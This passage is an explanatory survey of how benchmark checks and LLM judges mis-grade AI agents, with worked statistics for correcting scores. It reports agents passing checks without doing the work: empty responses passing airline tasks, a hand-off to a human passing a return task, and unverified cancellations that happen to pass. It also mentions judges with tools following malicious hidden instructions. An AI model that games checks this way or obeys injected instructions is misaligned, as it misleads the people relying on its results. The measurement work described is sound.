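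The experts may also have been too generous. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, a 2026 paper on automated graders, reports that another expert rechecked 30 of the runs labelled as successes and rejected eight. In one rejected run, the agent had to find an item pictured with a desktop screenshot but chose one with a phone screenshot. If many labels are wrong in this way, the rules missed fewer real successes than the 55.9% suggests.

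A fixed rule is not necessarily more accurate than an LLM judge. *An Illusion of Progress?* (2025) compared success rates from both with experts' success rates on the same data. The official rules differed from the experts by 9.8 points on average, and the paper's own LLM judge differed by 5.9. Part of the judge's advantage could come from false passes and false fails cancelling out in its success rate.

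*Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports an audit of OSWorld-Verified, which tests agents on ordinary computer programs. Reviewers checked every run that the benchmark had passed and found no grading mistakes. Two annotators then checked the runs it had failed. One judged 37 of them successful and the other 35, and they agreed on 34. In one case the agent had added a spreadsheet column at position D, but the grading script checked only column C.

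Sometimes a task's instructions leave out details that its tests require. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit that found many such tests in SWE-Bench Pro, a set of 731 programming tasks that the company had earlier recommended. An automated filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and five software engineers examined each one. They judged 249 to be broken, about a third of the benchmark, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher found 200. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation after the audit.

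Models can still pass some broken tasks. The best model had scored 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro, which would not have been possible if about 30% of the tasks were impossible. Some of the broken tasks had tests so weak that incomplete work could pass.

Benchmark writers may also want strict checks, because a benchmark that the best models fail looks more impressive. *FrontierPhysics* (2026), a test of physics research, warns that contributors can design checks to keep pass rates low, and that even a human expert's correct solution may then fail.

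### Bad results that the check accepts

Software tests run a program on chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. They cannot cover every input, and they usually don't measure whether the code is maintainable. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, has twice compared test results with human review.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. Its code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time. METR staff reviewed 15 submissions by hand and found none that a project could merge (add to its code) without further work. Only four of the 15 had passed the tests, and all four lacked adequate tests of their own, while one also had a fault in its main function. The reviewers estimated that fixing each of the four would take 26 minutes on average. Four is a small sample, and even if half of all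 test-passing code were ready to merge, a sample that size would contain none 6% of the time.

The follow-up, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), was much larger. Four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 code changes by AI models from 2024 and 2025. Of these, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The reviewers did not know whether a person or a model had written each change.

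Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. The reviewers accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68, so a rate of 34% becomes 50%. After this adjustment, the acceptance rate was still an average of 24 percentage points below the test score. METR concludes that maintainers would reject roughly half of the changes that pass the tests.

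METR's margin of error for the gap leaves out the uncertainty in the 68%. With 47 changes, the true figure could be from about 55% to 81%. The gap would then be between about 16 and 30 points, which is large in either case.

Whether the tests were wrong depends on what the developer wants to know. Maintainers rejected some changes for failing to fix the problem or for breaking other code, and the tests should have caught those. They rejected others for poor style, which matters if the developer wants code it can merge, but not if it only wants to know whether an agent can fix bugs. The agents also had no chance to respond to comments, as a human contributor normally would.

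Incomplete solutions can pass too. *Veritas* (2026) reports that in 36 of 106 tasks from DeepSWE, another programming benchmark, the official check still gave the correct solution full marks after one block of its changes was removed. Some of those blocks may not have mattered. A scoring rule for a genetics task had a clearer fault. It scored only the genes that belonged in the answer, so an agent could add any number of wrong ones without losing points.

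### Credit for doing nothing

*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) tested an agent that returned only empty responses on τ-bench's airline tasks. It passed 38% of them, while an agent based on GPT-4o passed 35%. Some tasks, like Raj Sanchez's cancellation, require the agent to refuse and leave the database unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes them. The TraderBench formula similarly favoured models that hardly traded.

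The 38% is 19 of the 50 tasks, so an agent that scores 50% could, at worst, have passed those 19 by doing nothing and completed only 6 of the 31 requests that required action. A developer can prevent this confusion by reporting scores for the two groups separately. For requests the agent should refuse, the check can also require it to look up the booking and explain the refusal to the customer.

An agent can also get credit for doing nothing when the customer's request is legitimate. In a retail task that Vaghasiya and colleagues examined, a customer asked to return two orders. The agent transferred the customer to a human without trying to make the return. It passed because the answer key specified an unchanged database.

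### Harm on the way to a good result

An agent can reach the right final state by a route that its employer would forbid, much as the bank balance in Vending-Bench 2 did not reveal lies to suppliers. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in customer service. Suppose a customer asks to cancel a flight that he says he booked this morning. The policy allows cancellation within 24 hours, and the agent cancels without looking up the booking. If the customer told the truth, the final database is correct and the agent passes, even though it would have made a forbidden cancellation if he had lied.

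To find such cases, the researchers had a language model turn the airline's policy into code. Whenever an agent changes the database, a program runs the relevant code and notes which facts the code needs to look up. The program then searches the earlier part of the run for tool calls that would have given the agent those facts, and counts a near miss if it finds none.

Six models each attempted 50 airline tasks four times in a corrected version of τ²-bench. Of the runs in which an agent tried to change the database, 8% to 17% ended in the correct state despite a near miss. These are shares of runs, although Im's summary describes them as shares of individual changes. Among all the runs that passed, including those with no changes, the share was about 7% to 16%.

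A near miss does no harm by itself, but it shows that the agent acted without knowing whether it was allowed to. Agents most often skipped checking whether a flight was available. The tool for that check was one of two that the researchers had added to the benchmark, so the rate of near misses might differ with other tools.

An agent may also pass a check without doing the task the check is meant to verify. In *Agent-as-a-Verifier*, Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that this had happened in some solutions a benchmark had accepted.

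### Grading the process as well

A careless agent passes an outcome-based test as long as the simulated customers are honest. Such near misses are a good reason to grade how an agent works as well as what it achieves. Adding dishonest customers to the test would expose the carelessness through outcomes alone, so process grading is most useful when a developer cannot build tests for all the situations where carelessness would matter.

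Some duties, such as getting Mei Davis's confirmation, do not show up in results, however many tests are run. A lender may be legally required to check an applicant's income even if every loan is repaid. Only the record of what the agent did can show whether it met such duties.

The process can also show why an agent failed. *Tracing LLM Reasoning Processes with Strategic Games* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) had twelve models play games in which each side has a fixed budget. Qwen-Plus won only 25.6% of its matches and exceeded its budget in about half of its turns, so a developer would know to fix the overspending first. Across the models, the correlation between overspending and winning was −0.95, partly because a model that breaks the rules forfeits the match.

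One objection to grading the process is that it brings back the language-model judge that outcome-based evaluation was meant to replace. Process is also harder to grade than outcomes. In *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, the automated grader agreed with people less often about process than about outcomes in all three settings tested. Im cites an experiment by Mohammadi in which judges found only 45% of the faults in runs that ended with a correct answer.

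A program can count budget overruns without a judge, but more complicated process checks need testing too. Rabinovich and colleagues had two models write code to find near misses, then compared the results with hand labels on about 400 runs. Claude Sonnet 4's code matched the labels exactly and found near misses in 7% of runs. GPT-5.1-Codex's code reported near misses in 17% of one agent's runs and 20% of the other's, and most of these were false alarms.

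A mistake in the process does not always make the result wrong. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026) gives agents multi-stage data-analysis problems, and at some points the agent should stop because its evidence is invalid. Experts read the final reports from 32 cases where an agent had gone wrong at such a point. In 15 cases, the report left out the invalid figure or used an acceptable substitute.

*Compositional Policy Violations* (2026) points out that every step in a workflow can pass its own check while the workflow as a whole breaks the policy. Suppose a manager must approve any refund above $500, and an agent pays a customer $1,200 in three refunds of $400. Each refund would pass its own check, so the developer also needs to check the total.

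It seems best to keep the process score separate from the outcome score and to use fixed rules for duties that are clear enough. A rule should require the agent to get the information, not to use a particular tool, so that an agent doesn't lose points for getting it another way. An LLM judge can then grade the rest, such as how clearly the agent explained a refusal.

Vaghasiya and colleagues built a benchmark along these lines, in which the judge cannot overturn a failed database or file check. The benchmark's verdicts matched the experts' on 401 of 420 runs, and the other 19 were good runs that the benchmark failed. The researchers wrote both the tasks and the checks, so another team might not do as well.

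### Auditing the check

Before testing a real agent, a developer can run the check on solutions whose quality is already known:

1. **A known-good solution should pass.** It is worth trying several that use different methods, since a single one may simply match the answer key. The FrontierPhysics authors' own solutions scored 96.2% on average under their grading criteria.
2. **A known-bad solution should fail.** The most informative kind is correct except for one important mistake, such as a refund to the wrong card. Almost any check will reject complete nonsense.
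3. **A do-nothing agent should fail** every task that requires action. Its score on the whole benchmark is also the least that a useful agent should beat.

*Veritas* shows why the last two tests need to be separate. Of 146 τ²-bench tasks, 33 had checks that rejected the do-nothing agent but accepted a solution with a small mistake. In another 24, the do-nothing agent passed the database comparison.

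These tests will miss mistakes and methods that the developer did not think of, so the next step is to read real runs, including both passes and failures. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) examined 150 runs that benchmarks had marked as failures and separated the agents' mistakes from grading errors, broken tasks and cases with too little evidence to decide. This is a useful way to sort failures, but a sample without passes cannot show how many bad runs the benchmarks passed.

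Reviewers should decide whether each run succeeded before they see the official verdict, and two people should label at least some of the same runs. The reviewers in the audit by Vaghasiya and colleagues spent 10.8 minutes per task. At that rate, reading 100 passes and 100 failures would take about 36 hours.

A benchmark needs more than one audit over its life. *Who Guards the Benchmarks?* (2026) notes that human-verified test suites can still reject correct solutions. A stronger agent may solve a task in a way that no earlier agent tried, so it makes sense to read a new sample whenever a much better model arrives.

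### Correcting the score

The best response to a faulty check is to repair it. If that is impractical, a developer who knows the error rates can still estimate the true success rate. Let q be the true rate and p the observed pass rate. The false-pass rate f is the share of bad runs that pass, and the false-fail rate m is the share of good runs that fail. Then:

p = q(1 − m) + (1 − q)f

Solving for q gives:

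q = (p − f) / (1 − f − m)

Suppose 5% of bad runs pass, 20% of good runs fail, and the observed pass rate is 50%. The true share of good runs is (0.50 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20) = 60%. Out of 100 runs, 60 are good and 48 of those pass. The other 40 are bad and 2 of those pass, which makes 50 passes in total.

Hand-checking passes and failures separately gives different percentages. In this example, 48 of the 50 passes are good (96%), and so are 12 of the 50 failures (24%). The developer can combine these directly:

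q = 0.50 × 0.96 + 0.50 × 0.24 = 0.60

Using 4% (the share of passes that were bad) as f and 24% (the share of failures that were good) as m in the earlier formula would wrongly give a true rate of 64%.

The hand-checked sample adds its own uncertainty. With 100 passes and 100 failures, the 60% has a margin of about 5 percentage points either way, even if the observed pass rate is exact. With 25 of each, the margin is about 9 points.

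Errors in the check also make agents look more alike. If a second agent has an observed pass rate of 65% and the same error rates, its true rate is (0.65 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 80%. The agents truly differ by 20 points, but the check shows only 15. The ranking is still right in this case, but on WebArena the rules understated Claude's success rate much more than Qwen's. A developer comparing two close agents should therefore hand-check a sample from each instead of assuming they share error rates.

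Correction doesn't work for a very poor grader, because small changes in the observed pass rate cause large changes in the corrected estimate. The small judge in Im's study passed about 97% of good episodes and 92% of bad ones, so m is 0.03, f is 0.92, and the formula divides by 0.05. A one-point change in the observed pass rate would move the estimate by 20 points. Im's database check had error rates of about 16% and 20%, so the formula divides by 0.64 and a one-point change moves the estimate by only about 1.6 points.

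## Grading open-ended tasks when outcomes are late, partial or missing

A company that asks an agent whether to enter a new market may wait three years to learn whether the advice was good. Policy advice can take even longer to evaluate, and by then many other things will have affected the result. A developer choosing between two agents this month has to grade something other than the full outcome.

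The options differ in how much they depend on judgment. An early measurement depends on it least. Checking claims one at a time depends on it more, followed by using a judge that gathers its own evidence, and then a judge that applies criteria written by experts. A blind comparison by human readers depends on judgment entirely. If even a few real outcomes are available, the developer can also use them to correct a judge's grades.

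### Early measurements

Some results arrive well before the final one. A product launch produces sign-ups in its first month, and a research plan may produce a pilot result. Statisticians call an early measurement a surrogate when it stands in for a later outcome. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) builds on the surrogate index, which uses past cases to estimate how early measurements predict the final outcome, then uses that relationship to predict outcomes for new cases.

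Suppose 60% of past launches with more than 1,000 early sign-ups made money, compared with 20% of the others. If 70% of the launches an agent recommends pass 1,000 sign-ups, the index predicts that 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 48% will make money.

This assumes that sign-ups mean the same thing for the new agent as they did in the past. An agent that recommends giving the product away will attract many users who never pay. If only 30% of its popular launches make money, the true share of all its launches that make money is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 27%. A change can also improve the early measurement but make the final outcome worse, which is called the surrogate paradox. Landesberg and Narayan note that this can happen even when the two are highly correlated.

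A measurement closer to the final outcome, such as paid orders, is harder to inflate in this way. But the company still has to carry out at least part of the advice. It also needs finished cases to learn from, and few companies have launched as many as a hundred products.

### Checkable claims

A memo also contains claims that a grader can check today. If it gives a market size of $40 million and predicted growth of 12% a year, the grader can check the first figure against its source and calculate that the second implies a market of about $70 million in five years. If the memo gives $90 million, it contains an arithmetic mistake. Graders can record predictions with short deadlines and score them later.

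Sun and colleagues built Agent-as-a-Verifier, which splits an agent's work in this way. Before any checking starts, one language model lists the agent's claims and notes which depend on which. Another writes the conditions that the final result must meet. This second model is given the task but not the agent's account of its work, so the agent cannot lower the standard by describing an easier task. A critic then looks for cases where a wrong result would meet every condition or a correct result would fail one.

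Writing the grading conditions from the task alone matters for memos, because a list of the memo's own claims omits whatever the memo left out. Every sentence in a memo can be true even if the memo overlooks a competitor about to enter the market. Conditions written from the task could require a section on competitors.

The share of true claims is a poor score, because an agent can raise it by adding easy facts. Counting mistakes in the claims that the recommendation depends on is more useful. Even then, a mistake does not prove the recommendation is wrong. In Agent-as-a-Verifier, a faulty step in the agent's argument removes support for the result but does not by itself make the result fail. The questions left after all the checks are usually the hardest, such as whether the likely profit justifies the risk.

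### Judges that gather evidence

A judge that reads only the finished work often lacks the evidence to check it. In *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026) gave seven models the records of about 2,200 agent runs and comparisons between runs, then hid parts of the same records. When several steps were replaced with one summary action, the models lost 31% of their previously correct verdicts. Hiding work that the agent had delegated to another agent had the same effect, and shortening the earlier history lost 20%. Restoring the hidden parts recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts.

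On one of the four benchmarks, Gemini 3.7 Flash lost 18% of its correct verdicts when a summary replaced steps and it judged directly, and 33% when it had to assess the evidence first. A lost verdict could be a wrong answer or no usable answer, and judges that had to cite their evidence declined to decide more often. A developer may prefer no verdict to a confident mistake, so the larger loss doesn't necessarily make the more careful method worse. A research agent's memo is also a summary of many searches, so the judge should receive the full record of those searches along with the memo.

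Sun and colleagues tested whether active checking produces better verdicts. They used 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, five for each of its 89 tasks, which agents carry out by typing commands into a computer. The benchmark's own tests had graded every run, and the verifier had to pick the best run for each task without seeing those grades. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because on the others all five runs had passed or all five had failed.

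Agent-as-a-Verifier ranked a passing run first on 30 of the 36 tasks. A judge that used the same model but read only the transcripts did so on 24. The judge's scores barely separated the runs, with 139 of 180 between 0.45 and 0.55.

The advantage may be smaller than six tasks. Sun and colleagues gave credit whenever a passing run was among those tied for first place, although a real user would have to pick one. The transcript judge's best published result, with a different model, was about 28 of 36. Active checking also took tens of minutes per run, while the transcript judge made about five comparisons per task, each taking a few seconds, so some of the improvement could come from the extra computing.

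In two of the six failures, the verifier accepted a bad run because it checked the agent's answer against data the agent had produced. In another two, it rejected the only good run because it read an instruction too literally. In the last two, it could not run the decisive checks. A verifier grading a strategy memo would make the first kind of mistake if it confirmed a sales forecast with the agent's own spreadsheet.

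Active checking also found a fault that the benchmark had missed. One task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue λ of a matrix A and the corresponding eigenvector v, which must satisfy Av = λv. For a two-by-two matrix with a and b in its top row, the agent's program calculated the eigenvector as [b, λ − a]. This is correct in exact arithmetic, but if λ and a are nearly equal, the computer can round their difference to zero. The verifier tried 4,083 matrices and found one for which the answer failed the equation. The benchmark had checked only one random matrix of each size. The failing matrix had entries of around 10²³, so few users would run into the fault, but the task had not excluded such inputs.

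Gathering evidence does not always help a judge. In tests by You and colleagues on three sets of paired answers, judges that gathered evidence had no consistent advantage. On JudgeBench, the best of them scored 66.7% and the other four scored between 45% and 52%, while the best ordinary reasoning judge scored 67.7%. Most of the judges were small models, and they could assess many of the answers without outside information, so the results are weak evidence of how well a frontier model would judge a memo by checking its sources. The researchers also warn that a judge with tools can misread what it finds or follow malicious instructions hidden in a document.

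### Rubrics written by experts

If a task has few facts to look up, experts can write criteria for good work and a judge can apply them. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably judges apply such criteria. They collected 2,458 examples, each with an agent's output, one criterion and a human label for whether the output met it. The outputs were research reports and much longer records of coding work.

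Balanced accuracy averages a judge's accuracy on criteria that the output met and its accuracy on those it did not, so a judge that passes everything scores 50%. By this measure, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on research reports, with 94.7%, and GPT-5.4 did best on coding, with 89.4%. Human annotators averaged 94.5% on research reports and 90.5% on coding, so the best judges did about as well as trained people. Several weaker judges scored below 75% on coding.

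Judges made two common mistakes, accepting partial success and adding requirements that the criterion did not contain. In one example of the first, a hidden instruction told an assistant to keep passwords and keys secret and not to mention the rule. The assistant refused to reveal a key but told the user about the rule. The criterion was whether it had avoided disclosing its instructions, and the judge passed it because it had kept the key secret.

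The three leading judges made mostly different mistakes, which overlapped on average by only 16% on research reports and 21% on coding, so a majority vote among them might correct many errors. Repeated votes from one judge helped, but the improvement mostly stopped after three to five votes.

These results apply to clear criteria, because Peng and colleagues removed any that depended on taste or on missing information, such as a demand for the "most up-to-date" facts with no date given. A rubric for a strategy memo may need the kind of criteria they removed, such as whether the memo weighs the main risks sensibly. A judge can also apply every criterion correctly and still give a bad grade if the experts chose the wrong criteria.

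It isn't obvious whether the judge should consider the whole rubric at once or in parts. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compares the two approaches on four kinds of work that experts had already graded. The table shows the average gap between the judge's grades and the experts' grades as a share of the scoring scale, so lower is better.

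| Work graded | GPT-4.1, whole rubric | GPT-4.1, split rubric | GPT-4o mini, whole rubric | GPT-4o mini, split rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.134 | 0.136 | 0.129 | 0.167 |
| Responses to harmful requests | 0.098 | 0.235 | 0.146 | 0.251 |
| Answers to biology questions | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.175 | 0.148 |
| Ordering DNA online | 0.038 | 0.086 | 0.105 | 0.131 |

Splitting helped only the smaller model on biology questions, and that difference was within the margin of error. For the essays and harmful requests, a language model divided the experts' rubric into smaller criteria, and an algorithm set their weights using artificial examples. The poor results there may be due to a bad division rather than to the use of separate criteria.

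Peng and colleagues found the opposite for coding records. Every judge became less accurate, often by more than ten points, when it checked four or five criteria in one call. On research reports, the number of criteria per call made little difference. The two studies used different models and kinds of rubric, so a developer should try checking criteria both together and separately on a few dozen expert-graded examples.

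RAND's report also compared GPT-4.1 with three non-experts on each of two tasks. The model's grades were slightly closer to the experts' grades than the non-experts' were on essays, and about as close on biology. Grading 47 essays cost $0.19 with the model and $300 with a person. This is good evidence that a model can replace an untrained grader, but experts still had to write the rubric and supply the grades used to check the model.

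### Whether better judges train better models

Developers also use judges' grades as rewards in training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, found that the most accurate judge does not always produce the best model. They trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions, with a judge grading each answer against a rubric. In one version the judge marked each criterion true or false, and in the other it gave a rating from 0 to 10.

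Ratings produced the better model in 10 of 16 comparisons, including 7 of the 8 that used GPT-OSS-20B, the stronger of the two judges. Yet GPT-OSS-20B's verdicts matched the reference labels less often when it used ratings.

During training, the model writes eight answers to each question and learns to favour those that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same score, it learns nothing from that question. Ratings break many of the ties that true-or-false verdicts leave, so they can be more useful for training even when they are slightly less accurate. Ties caused a similar problem when GPT-5 had to pick the best of four answers.

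With true-or-false verdicts, replacing the small judge with the more capable GPT-OSS-20B still improved the trained model in seven of eight comparisons, but some of the differences were tiny, such as 0.260 against 0.261 on a medical test. Language models also supplied the reference labels and the final grades, so the study does not show which judge would lead to the answers that doctors or scientists would rate highest.

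### Blind human comparison

When judging a memo takes mostly taste and experience, the developer can ask experts to compare two memos on the same question without telling them which agent wrote which. Showing the memos in random order and in the same format prevents some biases, but the experts may still prefer a fluent memo over one with sounder reasoning.

The main drawback is the time experts need. At 30 minutes a pair, reading the roughly 200 pairs needed to detect a 60% preference takes 100 hours, or 200 if two experts read every pair. Experts may also disagree, as the researchers who rated the TASTE proposals often did before discussing them. Including some memos by experienced people gives the developer a standard for comparison.

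Experts can prefer a plan that would have failed, so it helps to ask them for predictions too, such as the chance that each plan will break even within two years. If the company later carries out one of the plans, the developer can find out whose judgment to trust.

### Correcting a judge with a few outcomes

Often some outcomes do arrive, but too few to compare agents precisely. The developer can combine them with a judge's grades:

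estimate = average judge grade over all cases + average of (outcome − judge grade) over the cases with outcomes

Suppose a judge grades 1,000 of an agent's recommendations from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.70. The developer picks 100 of them at random and waits to see whether they succeed. The judge gave those 100 an average of 0.72, but only 58 succeeded. The judge was therefore too generous by 0.14, and the corrected estimate is:

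0.70 + (0.58 − 0.72) = 0.56

Statisticians call this prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that for pass-or-fail grades the estimate has no bias, however bad the judge is. A bad judge only makes it less precise. If the judge's grades have a standard deviation of 0.45, and the differences between outcomes and grades have a standard deviation of 0.35, the standard error is about:

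√(0.45²/1,000 + 0.35²/100) = 0.038

The 100 outcomes alone would give √(0.58 × 0.42 / 100) = 0.049. Reaching 0.038 without the judge would take about 170 outcomes, so the judge's grades are worth about 70 extra outcomes. (The formula treats the 100 cases as separate from the 1,000. Because they are among them here, the true error is slightly smaller.)

Without the correction, the judge's average of 0.70 would have a standard error of only 0.014 and a 95% confidence interval from 0.67 to 0.73. That interval is narrow but centred on the wrong number. The corrected interval, from about 0.49 to 0.63, is wider but reflects the uncertainty more accurately.

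Even with unlimited judging, the standard error would not fall below 0.035, whereas another 100 outcomes would reduce it to 0.029. If the standard deviation of the differences were above about 0.47, using the judge's grades would be worse than ignoring them. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a refinement that avoids this by multiplying the grades by a weight between 0 and 1. The method estimates the weight from the data, and the weight falls towards 0 when the grades add no information.

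That guarantee holds only for large samples. With very few outcomes, the correction can do worse than using the outcomes alone, so the paper's software requires at least 15 cases with known labels. Fifteen is a bare minimum, since the estimate in the example would then be uncertain by about 18 percentage points either way.

### One calibration for several agents

Landesberg and Narayan extend this idea to a developer who compares several models but wants to label the work of only one. They learn a curve that converts the judge's grades into expected labels. If answers the judge graded 0.9 had an average label of 0.7, the curve converts 0.9 to 0.7. The curve can never fall as the judge's grade rises, and a second version also accounts for the answer's length.

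The evaluation used 4,961 chatbot prompts answered by five systems, one of them deliberately unhelpful. With labels for 5% of the prompts, the method put 99% of pairs of systems in the right order. Averaged over tests with different numbers of prompts and labels, it was right 94% of the time. Four of the ten possible pairs included the unhelpful system, which should have been easy to place last.

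Confidence intervals based on the judge's raw grades missed the true value in all 50 repetitions. Landesberg and Narayan's intervals contained it about 95% of the time because they included the uncertainty in the curve. With 5% of the labels, that uncertainty made up about 90% of the total.

The method cost about a fourteenth as much as labelling everything. A label cost 16 times as much as a judge's grade, so if a grade costs 1 unit, labelling all five systems' answers would cost 5 × 16 = 80 units per prompt. Judging all five and labelling 5% of one system's answers costs 5 + 0.05 × 16 = 5.8 units. Labelling 5% of every system's answers, to check the curve on each, would raise the total to 9 units, or about a ninth of the cost of labelling everything.

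The developer still has to run each new system. Landesberg and Narayan also tried to estimate a new system's score by reweighting an old system's answers. Their standard version ordered only 38% of pairs correctly, and an improved version got 47% right. Both did poorly because the old system rarely wrote the kinds of answers the new one would give, and reweighting can't add them.

### When the correction fails

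The correction works only if the cases with outcomes are a random sample, and the cases whose outcomes arrive first usually aren't. A failed launch may be obvious within a month, while a successful one takes a year to confirm, so early results will make the agent look worse than it is. The developer should choose the sample first and then wait for all of its outcomes. A company that acts only on the advice it likes has the same problem, because it never learns how the rejected advice would have turned out.

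A correction learned from one agent may also be wrong for another. Suppose a second agent writes more persuasively, and the judge gives it an average score of 0.80 when its true success rate is 0.50. Subtracting the first agent's correction of 0.14 leaves 0.66, so the second agent appears to beat the first agent's 0.56 even though it is worse.

Landesberg and Narayan recommend collecting a few labels for each new system to check whether the average error of the corrected grades is still zero. In their test, three of the four new systems passed, and the unhelpful one failed because its true average was 0.31 lower than the curve predicted. When a system fails, they either fit a new curve or decline to report a score.

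That was a large error, and small ones are much harder to find. With a standard deviation of 0.35, 50 outcomes give the check a standard error of 0.05, which is enough to notice the second agent's remaining error of 0.16. An error of 0.05 would usually go unnoticed, and detecting it 80% of the time would take about 380 outcomes. If two agents are close, it is better to collect outcomes for both and correct each separately.

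If outcomes will never arrive, the developer can use experts' opinions instead. The corrected grade then estimates what the experts would have thought, including any mistakes they share. Landesberg and Narayan's labels came from GPT-5, so their results show that a cheap judge can predict a more expensive model's grades, but not that it can predict real outcomes.

When decisions are cheap and reversible, a company can observe the missing outcomes by carrying out a random sample of an agent's recommendations, including some that the company would normally reject.
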